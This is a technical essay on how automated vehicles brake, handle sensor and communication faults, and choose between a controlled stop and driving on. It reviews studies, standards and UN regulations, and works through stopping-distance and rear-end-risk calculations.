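Simulation studies often need a limit for comfortable braking. Hasan and colleagues, who proposed the cautious state, set the comfort limit at 3 m/s² and the hard-braking threshold at 6 m/s². They cite Horn and colleagues in support of a comfort limit, but that study tested nothing above 1.5 m/s². They don't derive the 6 m/s² threshold.

Data from everyday driving better support the lower number. De Winkel and colleagues cite a large study of ordinary journeys in which 99% of acceleration events stayed below 2.85 m/s². In their own recordings from The Hague, the corresponding figure was 2.2 m/s². Therefore, 3 m/s² is a reasonable upper bound for the braking passengers normally experience, although these figures don't show that passengers find it comfortable.

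ISO 22179, the international standard for adaptive cruise control that works at all speeds, allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s², depending on speed, and limits jerk to between 2.5 and 5 m/s³. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical grounds for these values. Hoberock (1976) had already concluded, in *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles*, that the studies differed too much to establish whether passengers would accept any specific combination of acceleration and jerk.

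The higher limit depends more on tyre grip than on passenger comfort. A car on a dry road can usually brake at 8 m/s² or more, so braking at 6 m/s² leaves some grip unused. On a wet road it may use most of the available grip, and on ice the car cannot brake that hard.

The choice of deceleration limit can change a study's conclusion. In Hasan and colleagues' simulation, both kinds of warning kept the car within 3 m/s², but the required deceleration peaked at about 2.0 m/s² with the accurate warning and 2.9 m/s² with the misplaced one. The track study with 41 people would support a limit of 2.5 m/s² just as well, and under that limit only the accurate warning would pass.

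### Stopping distance and the price of smoothness

The table gives the distance a car needs to stop from 25 m/s (90 km/h), excluding any detection delay. The second column is for full braking from the first instant, and the other two are for braking that builds up at a fixed jerk.

| Deceleration | Immediate | Built up at 5 m/s³ | Built up at 1 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 156 m | 161 m | 181 m |
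| 3 m/s² | 104 m | 112 m | 141 m |
| 4 m/s² | 78 m | 88 m | 125 m |
| 6 m/s² | 52 m | 67 m | 118 m |

At 1 m/s³, the car takes three seconds to reach 3 m/s². It covers 70.5 m in that time and is still travelling at 20.5 m/s, so it needs another 70 m to stop. In general, the gradual start adds

extra distance = v × T/2 − a × T²/24

where T is the build-up time, a divided by the jerk. The first term dominates at high speed, and a build-up of three seconds costs almost as much distance as a reaction delay of 1.5 seconds.

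A low jerk limit also removes most of the benefit of harder braking. A car that builds up to 6 m/s² at 1 m/s³ needs 118 m to stop, more than one that brakes at 3 m/s² from the start. Emergency braking therefore needs a much higher jerk limit than everyday braking, or no limit.

Easing off the brakes at the end of a stop adds much less distance than applying them gradually at the start. Passengers feel a jolt when a car halts with the brakes still fully applied, because the deceleration drops to zero instantly. If the car instead releases the brakes at 1 m/s³ over the last three seconds of a stop at 3 m/s², it travels only about 1.1 m farther, because it is already moving slowly. A planner that is short of room should therefore apply the brakes more abruptly before it gives up the gradual release.

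The smooth stop takes 141 m, which leaves a margin of 9 m for the obstacle at 150 m. Before braking, the car covers that distance in less than 0.4 seconds. If a detector takes half a second to raise an alarm, the car would have to brake harder or build up the braking faster.

### The driver behind

A hard stop is dangerous if the driver behind cannot match it. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, and the leader brakes at a. The follower reacts after time t and then brakes at b, which is harder than a. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by ½at², and the leader becomes slower than the follower by at. Once the follower brakes, that difference in speed falls at the rate b − a, and the gap shrinks by a further (at)²/2(b − a) before the speeds match. Together that gives

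lost gap = ½at² × b/(b − a)

provided that the speeds match before the leader stops. If they do not, the lost gap is the distance the follower covers while reacting and braking to a standstill, minus the leader's stopping distance.

The table compares an alert driver, who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², with a slower one, who takes 2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². Both start at 25 m/s.

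| Leader's braking | Gap lost, alert driver | Gap lost, slower driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 3.4 m | 8 m |
| 3 m/s² | 7 m | 24 m |
| 4 m/s² | 13.5 m | 50 m |
| 6 m/s² | 37.5 m | 76 m |

At this speed, a one-second gap is 25 m. With that gap, the alert driver avoids a crash if the leader brakes at no more than about 4.8 m/s². If the leader brakes at 6 m/s², the alert driver hits it after about 3.5 seconds, at a relative speed of 32 km/h. The driver who reacts more slowly barely avoids a crash when the leader brakes at 3 m/s², and needs a two-second gap at 4 m/s², the limit that UN Regulation 157 sets for a controlled stop.

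By these figures, the claim by Hasan and colleagues that slowing within the limits of comfort creates no rear-end risk holds only under some conditions. When their car slows from 90 to 60 km/h at 2 m/s², even the slower-reacting driver behind loses only 8 m of the gap, so the claim is sound for anyone who is watching the road. If the car braked to a full stop at their comfort limit of 3 m/s², the same driver, following one second behind, would stop 1 m from it. A driver who looks away for five seconds would hit the car even if it braked at 2 m/s².

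A gradual start helps the driver behind if the brake lights come on at once. If the leader builds up to 3 m/s² at 1 m/s³ and the alert driver reacts to the lights as before, the gap shrinks by less than 1 m instead of 7 m. Drivers often respond to light braking by only lifting off the accelerator, so the real benefit is smaller. The extra 36 m that a smooth stop needs also gives the traffic behind more time to slow down.

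### Comfort as a cost and safety as a limit

Planning software usually compares many possible movements using a cost function, which adds up undesirable features such as deceleration, jerk and lost time, each weighted by its importance. The software then selects the movement with the lowest total. This works well for choosing between safe ways to slow down, but it can fail badly if a collision is treated as just another item in the sum.

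Take a car at 25 m/s with a stationary obstacle 100 m ahead. It needs to brake at 3.125 m/s² to stop in time. An invented planner chooses a constant deceleration a that minimises

cost = w × a² + overrun

where w is the weight on comfort and the overrun is the number of metres by which the stop would be too long. With w = 10, the lowest cost is at 2.5 m/s². The discomfort then costs 62.5 and the overrun of 25 m costs 25, for a total of 87.5. Stopping in time would cost 97.7, all of it discomfort. The planner therefore selects the gentler braking, and the car hits the obstacle at 40 km/h.

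Reducing the weight to 5 lets the car stop just in time in this case, but the planner then never brakes harder than about 3.15 m/s², no matter how close the obstacle is. If the obstacle is 75 m away, the car hits it at about 44 km/h, although its brakes could easily have prevented the crash. A designer who tested the planner only at 100 m would miss this.

The remedy is to require that the stopping distance plus a margin not exceed the distance to the obstacle. The planner discards every movement that breaks this constraint before it compares costs, so the comfort weight affects only the choice among movements that stop in time. With no delay and a margin of 5 m, the car must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more for the obstacle at 100 m and 4.5 m/s² or more for the one at 75 m. A patent application, *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB) with Occupant States Input* (2024), describes a similar order of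 steps. The system derives a range of safe decelerations from the car's speed and the distance to obstacles, which can include a vehicle behind, and also takes the passengers' state into account.

Sometimes no deceleration satisfies every constraint. With an obstacle 50 m ahead, the car must brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop in time, but an alert driver one second behind can avoid hitting it only if it brakes at no more than 4.8 m/s². If the car brakes at 4.8 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h, and the driver behind may run into it as well. If it brakes at 6.25 m/s², it stops in time, but the driver behind hits it at a relative speed of about 35 km/h. When the obstacle is certainly there, and especially when it is a person, braking harder is the better choice. The planner therefore needs to rank its constraints by priority, because otherwise it may return no plan.

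An unconfirmed report complicates that order, since hard braking could cause a rear-end crash for an obstacle that does not exist. If the planner treated the report as certain, every false message would trigger an emergency stop. Adding the report as another term in the cost function would bring back the problem with the weights. The planner could instead use the constraint to ensure that the car can still stop before the reported position, at a deceleration the traffic behind can tolerate, and delay stopping until better evidence arrives.

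For the obstacle at 150 m, braking gently right away is enough to meet that requirement. After five seconds of braking at 2 m/s², the car could still stop in time by braking at 2.25 m/s².

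## Degraded modes and the controlled stop

Slowing gently makes sense while a car's sensors can still resolve the uncertainty. If the sensors or the computer that interprets their data fails, waiting won't provide better evidence. The car then has to drive or stop using whatever still works, so engineers decide in advance how it should react to each fault.

### A car with two channels

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with two channels, each a complete chain from sensors to steering and brakes. The nominal channel handles everyday driving with the full set of sensors and powerful computers. The safety channel has a few sensors of its own, simpler software, and a separate controller and data network. It runs on standby and can take over from the nominal channel. An additional emergency channel uses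 no sensors and can only brake. The Boeing 777's flight controls have three full channels and a voter, but Fu and colleagues consider that too expensive for cars.

Monitoring software checks the sensors and computers in both channels. The main computer and the safety controller also send each other test queries, and each must respond correctly and on time. The mode depends on which part fails.

| Mode | Fault that triggers it | What the car does | What must still work |
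|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Safety sensor or safety controller | Drives to the nearest repair shop in normal comfort | The whole nominal channel |
| Comfort stop | Nominal sensor or driving software, or conditions outside the operating domain | Pulls over gently | The whole safety channel |
| Safe stop | Main computer's own monitor, or the primary network | Pulls over quickly or stops in its lane | The whole safety channel, which first cuts the main computer's power |
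| Emergency stop | A further fault during a detour or comfort stop | Brakes as fast as possible without sensors | Main computer's monitor, primary network and brakes |

A car that has lost its backup can still drive comfortably because the nominal channel, which does the driving, is intact. But during a detour it has no second channel to pull it over, so if a camera then fails, it can only brake blindly. Suppose the nominal channel develops a fault once in 10,000 hours (an invented figure). About one in 20,000 half-hour detours would then end in a blind stop, compared with one in 120,000 five-minute detours. Fu and colleagues give no limit for the length of the detour.

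Blind braking works best on a straight road. From 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52 m to stop. With its wheels straight on a bend of 1,000 m radius, it drifts 52²/(2 × 1,000), or about 1.4 m, to the side. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it would cross the lane line before it stopped.

Fu and colleagues also work through a case with three faults in a row. A sensor starts to produce false data, and a monitor detects this but fails before it can report it. The main computer detects the monitor's failure and shuts down the driving software, so the safety channel begins a comfort stop. Then the safety controller stops communicating, and the main computer brakes blindly.

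### What the proof covers

Switching between so many parts can go wrong in ways that test drives rarely reveal. Fu and colleagues therefore described every component as a set of states and transitions, and used a program called a model checker to examine every combination the model could reach. The final version had over a billion states and took several days to check. It met five requirements:

- The system never reaches a deadlock, a state in which nothing further can happen.
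- Exactly one working component controls the car at any time.
- The remaining three ensure that each mode gives way to the right next one when a fault requires it.

An earlier version passed every check when the network had room for one or two waiting messages, but with room for three, the model checker found a deadlock after more than ten days of computing. Reports about a faulty safety sensor had filled the primary network, so the main computer could not send the command to start the detour. The researchers fixed this by letting the computer receive reports while its own command was waiting.

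The proof assumes that every fault is permanent, that the software always detects it, that changes of mode are instant and never fail, and that the power supply and the safety channel's network never fail. The model treats a car as safe as soon as it enters a safe stop or emergency stop, although a car travelling at 90 km/h needs another 39 m to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². The model also excludes combinations of faults that would leave no mode available, so part of the guarantee is true by assumption.

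Fu and colleagues proved that the switching logic does not jam once the car knows what has failed. This is useful, as the deadlock showed, but the proof does not establish whether the car will detect the fault or can complete the stop safely. For suspect data, the assumptions that matter most are that the car detects the fault and that its safety sensors go silent when they fail. The proof does not cover a safety sensor that keeps reporting an empty shoulder when a lorry is parked there.

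### How serious is the fault?

*Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2023) puts a separate step between diagnosing a fault and reacting to it. Diagnosis first detects the fault, then locates it, and finally determines its type and size. The next step classifies the fault by whether the car can continue normally, must switch to a degraded mode or must stop.

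Lodder and colleagues suggest basing a fault's class on the component's safety integrity level and the car's backup hardware. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 grades integrity levels from A to D, with D the strictest. Because backup hardware varies, the same fault can be minor in one car and severe in another. Losing the front radar may only require a lower speed if lidar covers the same stretch of road, but it can require a stop if nothing else measures the distance ahead. The researchers did not build this classifier, and their simulations begin after the car has identified a severe fault.

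### Choosing where to stop

ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres (2024) sets out which changes a vehicle may make from one type of stop to another. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), a study from Keio University in Japan, summarises the types as a straight stop, which uses only the brakes; an in-lane stop, which also requires steering; and a shoulder stop. If the vehicle can reach the shoulder, it should stop there rather than in its own lane. Once it has begun a simpler manoeuvre, it should generally not change to a more complex one.

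The choice depends on what still works and how long the car can rely on it. The table is based on an assumed speed of 90 km/h and braking at 4 m/s². For a stop on the shoulder, it also includes a 3.2-second lane change before braking.

| Stopping place | What the car needs | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own lane, straight ahead | Brakes | 6 s | 78 m |
| Own lane, following the markings | Brakes, steering and a view of the markings | 6 s | 78 m |
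| Shoulder, from the next lane | The same, plus a clear view of the shoulder | 9 s | 158 m |
| Exit 2 km ahead, at 60 km/h | Everything needed for ordinary driving at that speed | 2 min | 2 km |

Reaching the exit takes about twenty times as long as stopping in the lane. A car that has lost only its radio link can easily keep driving that long, but one with doubtful front sensors cannot. Fu and colleagues cite an estimate that the search for a safe place may take several minutes, so their design lets the car switch to a more severe mode during a comfort stop. Researchers have separately studied the harm a stopped vehicle can cause, which also affects the choice of place.

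### Calculating the way to the shoulder

To reach the shoulder, the car needs a path and a controller that can follow it despite the fault. Lodder and colleagues use a fifth-degree polynomial from the middle of the lane to the middle of the shoulder. A common version is

y = D × (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

where y is the sideways distance covered so far, D is the total and s rises from 0 to 1 during the lane change. The car starts and finishes without any sideways speed or acceleration. If the lane change takes T seconds, the sideways acceleration peaks at about 5.77 × D/T². For a distance of 3.5 m and a limit of 2 m/s², T must be at least 3.2 seconds, the value used in the table.

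The controller uses model predictive control. Every hundredth of a second, it predicts the car's movement over the next 0.3 seconds, finds the steering and braking commands with the lowest cost, applies the first of them and starts again. The cost of each predicted step is

J = 10(v_ref − v)² + 100(y_ref − y)² + (θ_ref − θ)² + 0.5a² + δ²

where v is the speed, y the sideways position, θ the heading, a the requested acceleration and δ the steering angle. The values marked "ref" are the targets. Being 10 cm off the path costs as much as braking at 1.4 m/s², so the controller gives high priority to staying on the path.

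The controller must also stay within fixed limits based on comfort and the car's physical abilities. These are 3.5 m/s² for braking, 2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 degrees for the angle of the front wheels. If no command meets every limit, the calculation has no solution. Lodder and colleagues assume this does not happen, but suggest allowing the controller to exceed some limits with a large penalty.

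The researchers simulated a string of three cars in which the middle one had to park on the shoulder. It either braked from the start, while still in its lane, or left the lane before braking.

| | Brakes from the start | Leaves the lane first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | 8.2 s | 10.8 s |
| Distance to stop | 118 m | 191 m |
| Time for the last car to close the gap | 13.9 s | 7.6 s |

The second strategy takes 2.6 seconds and 73 m more, equivalent to driving on at about 100 km/h before braking. It disrupts the last car less and puts smaller sideways loads on the faulty one, so Lodder and colleagues recommend it where the surroundings allow. That advice suits a car with a mechanical fault and reliable sensors. If the car's data about the road ahead may be wrong, reducing disruption to the traffic behind doesn't justify driving another 73 m at full speed.

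The researchers also simulated a power-steering failure that halved every steering movement. A controller that did not know about the failure steered more, and less smoothly. Once the researchers added the failure to its prediction model, the controller commanded twice the steering angle, and the largest deviation the failure caused from the intended path fell by up to a third, to under 0.013 mm. No real car is that accurate. The simulated car was because it obeyed almost the same equations as the controller's model, the road was straight, there was no traffic to avoid and the controller knew the exact size of the fault. The result shows why it helps to identify a fault precisely, but not how well a real car with this fault would steer.

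### Stopping with part of the view missing

Lodder and colleagues assumed that the car could perceive its surroundings, whereas the Keio study deals with motorway driving after a car has lost some of its sensors. The researchers gave their simulated car one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, and worked out which data each manoeuvre requires. Their software chooses a manoeuvre according to which data is missing.

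| Missing data | Manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Lane markings, after the front cameras fail | Straight stop |
| View of the right-hand lane or the shoulder | Stop in the lane |
| View of the car's own lane, ahead or behind | Stop in the lane, or a straight stop if the markings are missing too, with the blind area treated as occupied |
| Nothing needed for moving right | Slow down, wait for a gap and move to the shoulder |

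If only the lidar or only the radar covers an object, the software assumes the worst case within that sensor's known error. For example, if the long-range radar measures an object at 50 m with an error of up to 3 m, the software treats it as 47 m away. If both sensors fail in one direction, the software places a virtual object there. A virtual object ahead of the car is a stationary obstacle where a vehicle was last detected, or 200 m away if the lane was empty. One behind the car is a vehicle approaching at the speed limit, and one in a neighbouring lane is a vehicle keeping pace with the car.

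For a virtual obstacle ahead, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (D − x) × 0.9)

where D is the distance to the last vehicle when the sensors failed and x is how far the car has travelled since. The factor 0.9 provides a 10% margin. The car brakes at between 2 and 6 m/s². If a real vehicle behind has a time to collision of less than five seconds, the car holds its speed to give that driver time, unless the obstacle ahead already requires at least 4 m/s².

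The researchers linked the decision software, written in MATLAB, to the driving simulator CARLA and ran three scenarios.

The car was travelling at 25 m/s when it lost its lidar and front radars, leaving it without a front view. The last vehicle it had detected was 100 m ahead, and a real vehicle was 50 m behind, approaching at 27 m/s. The car interrupted its braking three times for the vehicle behind, then stopped 1.3 m short of the virtual obstacle.

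In the second scenario, the rear view was missing. The car was travelling at 22 m/s, 80 m behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s, while a third vehicle approached from 50 m behind at 30 m/s. The car mostly held its speed for the first five seconds, braking only briefly when the vehicle ahead slowed down, and then stopped without a collision. A simpler version that braked at a constant 4 m/s² was hit from behind after 2.75 seconds.

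The car was in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway with its left view missing. It braked at 4 m/s² for 2.1 seconds because of a slower vehicle ahead. It then waited for traffic on the right, changed lanes after 7.5 seconds and again after 12.1 seconds, and stopped on the shoulder.

In the first result, the researchers counted the car as stopped at 2 m/s because of a limitation in the simulator. From that speed it needs another 0.3 to 1 m to stop, depending on how hard it brakes, which could use up most of the 1.3 m. The virtual obstacle is also a very pessimistic assumption. A real vehicle ahead, travelling at the same 25 m/s, would need another 52 m to stop even if it braked at 6 m/s². The software thus puts the driver behind at risk to avoid an obstacle that probably does not exist. The researchers acknowledge this conflict and leave it for later work.

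Holding speed in the second scenario is easier to justify. The simulated driver behind takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so if the car in front held its speed, the gap would shrink from 50 m to 26 m before the two speeds matched. However, this driver reacts to a message on the outside of a car that is not yet braking, and some drivers might ignore it. The simpler version was also a weak baseline, because it braked hard at once when the vehicle 80 m ahead did not require it.

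Some of the reported times do not follow from the stated starting conditions. In the first scenario, the time to collision with the vehicle behind starts at 25 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² for 0.54 seconds would reduce it only to about 9 seconds, but the reported value is already below the five-second limit by then. A similar calculation puts the crash in the second scenario after about 3.6 seconds, or slightly earlier if the distances were measured without allowing for the length of the cars. The simulations therefore support the general idea of adapting the stop to the missing view better than they support the particular thresholds.

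All three scenarios assume that a sensor fails completely and that the car detects the failure. If a lidar keeps delivering plausible but false data, these rules don't apply until the software classifies the lidar as failed.

### Monitored zones and remote staff

One way to make that declaration is to compare sensors only where a disagreement matters. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) defines a Safe Zone around the car, with a size and shape that depend on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. Monitoring software compares the objects that different recognition programs report inside this zone. The car therefore reacts to a disagreement about an object in its path but not to one about a vehicle three lanes away.

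The zone has two parts. The larger Focus Zone applies when all functions are available, and the smaller Clear Zone applies in degraded modes, for example with a lower top speed. A slower car needs less room to brake, so the smaller zone is enough, and the car can pass objects it would have stopped for in normal driving. Aslam and colleagues describe this mode but did not test it in this study, where they used the whole zone throughout.

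The test car, a VW ID.3, drove in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the way. The camera program detected a truck and the lidar program detected no vehicle, so the car made an emergency stop. The design uses a majority vote to exclude a program that is wrong, but with only two programs, the monitor could detect the disagreement without being able to identify which program was right.

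A second monitor flags scenes unlike those in the recognition program's training data. When a person lay on the ground in front of the car, the monitor reported an anomaly and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers then retrained the program with the recorded data. In the repeat test, the program recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Retraining removed one false alarm about the data, but the car still has to stop, now because it has recognised a pedestrian. The repeat test used the kind of scene the program had just been trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the program handles other unusual poses.

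Aslam and colleagues eventually intend this second monitor to switch the car to a simpler recognition program that groups lidar points by size and shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. That would let the car continue in a degraded mode when the learned program can't handle its input. They have not yet tested the switch, so both of their demonstrations ended with the most severe reaction.

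If the car cannot resolve a problem, it alerts a remote control centre. Staff there see the camera and lidar data, and can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send somebody to help. Responsibility returns to the car only when the operator confirms that the problem is over. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles, by contrast, do not allow a remote operator to drive the car.

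The link also limits what the operator can see. Aslam and colleagues put the output of their project's sensors at 33.3 GB per kilometre. At 30 km/h that is about 2.2 gigabits a second, far more than an ordinary mobile connection can upload. If the link fails as well, the car must still be able to stop by itself. A British paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), suggests considering UN requirements for vehicles that expect remote support and do not get it.

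### Handing over to a driver

In a Level 3 car, the fallback can be the person in the driver's seat. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the rules for automated lane keeping, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without further commands from the driver. When the system reaches its limits or detects a failure, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it may begin immediately if the failure is severe.

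During the manoeuvre, the car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Later amendments allow lane changes during the manoeuvre under certain conditions.

At 90 km/h, a car with suspect sensor data travels 250 m while it waits ten seconds for the driver to take over, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 78 m. It therefore cannot rely on the driver to deal with an obstacle reported 150 m ahead. The car also has to drive safely while it waits, and predictions without new sensor readings remain useful for only a second or two. It therefore needs enough working sensors to drive in a degraded mode, unless the fault is severe enough to justify stopping immediately.

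Several countries want stricter handover rules in the new UN regulation. In proposals that GlobalAutoRegs lists from late September and early October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council ask for these changes:

- The car gives up control gradually as the person takes over, and may take it back if the vehicle is not under safe control.
- The person must be in a position to operate the controls. Touching the steering wheel is not enough.
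- The car suspends any films or games it provides when the handover begins.
- If the person is not ready in time, the car ends the handover and seeks a mitigated risk condition. If there is too little time to begin with, it does so straight away.

The last point would suit sudden sensor faults, because the car would not have to start a handover it could not finish.

### Stopping under the new UN rules

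The UN's vehicle-rules forum voted in June 2026 for two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The scope of Regulation 185 includes cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The vote alone does not bring the regulation into force. Countries have six months after formal notice to object, a period still running in early December. The regulation will not apply in a country that objects, under the procedure in that notice (United Nations, 2026).

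According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft guidance, the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state is. Manufacturers can therefore choose between the manoeuvres described above. The guidance mentions a full stop with the parking brake on, with hazard lights only as a possible addition. Regulation 157 requires hazard lights from the start of the manoeuvre, when they can still warn the driver behind.

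Where the vehicle should stop is less clear. In April, the engineering body SAE commented that a vehicle leaving its operational domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not a person is available as a fallback (GlobalAutoRegs). A second SAE comment pointed out that the draft did not define an unsafe stopping place (GlobalAutoRegs). The word "aim" allows for a car that can only stop in its own lane, but leaves open whether regulators should judge that car by what it could still do or by what a car with working sensors would have done. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes this as the distinction between attainable and expected conditions.

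The drafting committee amended the fallback requirements once more before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Discussion continued after the vote. A British paper from September, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, gives faults, collisions, remote shutdown, a failed handover and leaving the operational domain as reasons for a controlled stop. It leaves open how to define the stopped condition, how to assess its risks and what the vehicle must do afterwards.

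One of those questions is whether the automated system must switch itself off once the car has stopped. Switching off is a sensible precaution after a real sensor failure, but after a false alarm it could leave a working car in a traffic lane until somebody comes to move it.

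## Stopping compared with driving on

A car that stops because of suspect data can no longer hit anyone ahead, but it becomes an obstacle that can endanger its own passengers, the drivers behind and anyone waiting for an ambulance it blocks. Whether stopping reduces the total danger depends mainly on where the car stops, how long it stays there and how dangerous driving on would have been.

### How long the car stands there

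In a lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, 20 drivers a minute approach a stopped car. Suppose one driver in 100,000 fails to react and hits it, a figure invented for illustration. The collision risk is then 0.04% for a two-minute stop, which 40 drivers approach, and about 2.4% for a two-hour stop, which 2,400 approach. If the possible collisions are equally serious, stopping is better than driving on only when driving on carries a risk above 0.04% for the short stop or 2.4% for the long one.

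Traffic speed matters just as much. A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18 m to stop from 30 km/h and 143 m from 120 km/h. Most drivers on a city street will see a stopped car in time, but on a motorway a bend or a lorry ahead can hide it until they are too close to stop.

### A simulated junction without traffic-light data

Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026), in *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, compared stopping with driving on at a junction with traffic lights. They simulated a street in South Carolina where automated cars receive the state of the lights by radio (SPaT messages) ten times a second. A simulated attacker then blocked many of the messages for 100 seconds. A car that had received no valid message for half a second began a one-second switch to one of two reactions:

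- It braked at 3 m/s² and waited before the stop line until a new message arrived.
- It drove on with ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), without knowing when the light was red.

Automated cars made up 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 90% of the traffic. The other drivers were all cautious, all normal, all assertive or all aggressive. On average, cautious drivers kept a time gap of 2 seconds and aggressive drivers kept one of 0.8 seconds. Aggressive drivers went through lights that had been red for up to about 0.9 seconds and had a 40% chance of ignoring a vehicle with priority.

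Bello and colleagues planned ten runs, each with different random traffic, for every combination of share, driver type and reaction, with and without the attack. Of these 960 runs, 954 finished. They compared each attacked run with one that had the same settings and random traffic but no attack, so differences in traffic volume or driving style could not explain the result.

| Change caused by the attack | Cars stop | Cars drive on |
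|---|---|---|
| Red-light running by automated cars | +12% (not significant) | +68% |
| Crossing conflicts | −22% | −3% (not significant) |
| Share of critical rear-end conflicts | −2.7 percentage points | −3.1 percentage points |
| Hard braking | +18% (borderline) | +16% (not significant) |

A crossing conflict is one where the post-encroachment time is below 2 seconds. A rear-end conflict is critical if the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds. Hard braking means a peak deceleration of at least 4 m/s².

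The clearest difference is in red-light running. Cars that drove on ran 68% more red lights than in the matching runs without an attack. The 12% rise among cars that stopped could be chance or a real increase. Some cars were too close to the line to stop in time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 m in the 1.5 seconds before it reacts and needs another 32 m to stop at 3 m/s². If the messages cease when it is less than 53 m from the line, it has to brake harder than that to stop in time.

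Hard braking differs little between the two reactions. The estimates are 18% and 16%, and only the 18% estimate is borderline statistically significant. The planned stop uses a deceleration of 3 m/s², which is below the threshold for hard braking, so the increase must come from other braking, for example by drivers behind.

When automated cars drove on, the attack's effect on hard braking depended on the type of driver. It added almost no hard braking among cautious drivers, but about eight episodes per 1,000 vehicle-seconds (the combined time all vehicles spend in the area) among aggressive drivers. An aggressive driver who follows closely has to brake hard where a cautious driver would have left enough room. Driver type had no detectable influence on how much the attack increased red-light running.

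These effects are small compared with the differences between drivers. Even without an attack, hard braking was about 13 times as common with aggressive drivers as with cautious ones, and the share of critical rear-end conflicts was 18 times as high. A manufacturer that tested its fallback only among cautious drivers could therefore miss the extra hard braking.

### Missing messages without an attacker

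Even in the runs without an attack, the proportion of traffic-light messages that arrived fell from 61% to 26% as more automated cars shared the channel. The attack lowered it to about 18% when most cars were automated.

A car considers its data out of date after about five missed messages in a row. If each message succeeds or fails independently, as in the simulation, the chance of five consecutive failures is

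(1 − delivery rate)⁵

which gives 0.9% at a delivery rate of 61%, 22% at 26% and 37% at 18%. With many automated cars on the road, losing the data was therefore already common before the attacker did anything. Bello and colleagues found that red-light running depended on how many messages arrived, whatever had caused the losses.

The 68% thus measures only what the attack added to an unreliable link. The full difference between having the data and losing it would be larger. The two percentages for red-light running have different baselines, one for cars that stop and one for cars that drive on, so they do not show how many more violations one reaction produces than the other.

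### Why fewer conflicts did not mean a safer junction

The attack significantly reduced three of the four conflict figures, but more automated cars crossed on red. Bello and colleagues attribute the fall in rear-end conflicts to shorter queues. Cars that did not register the red light stopped less often, so fewer cars closed in on another at the back of a queue. The effect was largest with aggressive drivers, who, without the attack, caused the most stop-and-go traffic.

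That explanation works less well for the cars that stopped, yet their rear-end figure fell almost as much as that of the cars that drove on. The definition of a conflict may have contributed to the drop, because it counts only a moving car that is closing on the one ahead. A row of stationary cars therefore produces no conflicts, however long it blocks the road.

A similar effect probably explains why crossing conflicts fell 22% when cars stopped, since a car waiting before the line does not cross anybody's path. Stopping gives crossing traffic some protection, but the figure does not count the delay to everyone behind the waiting car.

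Running a red light does not always count as a conflict in the simulation either. If a car crosses on red and another vehicle reaches the same spot three seconds later, no conflict is recorded, even though the two would have collided with slightly different timing. Automated cars rarely ran red lights in the simulation, and Bello and colleagues caution that crossing conflicts were unchanged only at the traffic volume they tested. Busier cross traffic would leave fewer safe gaps for a car that enters on red.

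### What a working camera would change

The result depends on the assumption that the simulated cars use the radio message, not a camera, to decide whether to stop. Bello and colleagues acknowledge that a real automated car can read the light with a camera. However, a camera cannot supply the time until the light changes, and a lorry can block its view.

A car that lost the messages could still stop for a red light if it had a working camera. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s², it would need to recognise the light from about 39 m away. It might brake less smoothly, but driving on would no longer mean running red lights unknowingly. Stopping whenever the messages were lost would then look much worse than driving on, because a car that halted at a visible green light would surprise the drivers behind for no benefit.

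Suppose the camera identifies the light on 99% of approaches and fails independently of the radio. If all the red-light running in the simulation came from missing messages, the camera would cut it to about a hundredth, both with and without the attack. The attack would still increase red-light running by 68%, but from a much lower starting level.

The sensible policy for such a car would be to follow the camera when the light is in view and stop only when neither source shows its state. Bello and colleagues did not test this policy. It would fail if sun glare or a tall vehicle hid the light just as the messages stopped, so the car would still need a way to stop before the line. A power cut is a different problem, because even a camera that works perfectly may have no lit signal to read.

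### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing to the state regulator (Waymo (2026)). Its cars treat a junction with a dark traffic light as one where everyone must stop and take turns, a form of degraded mode. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

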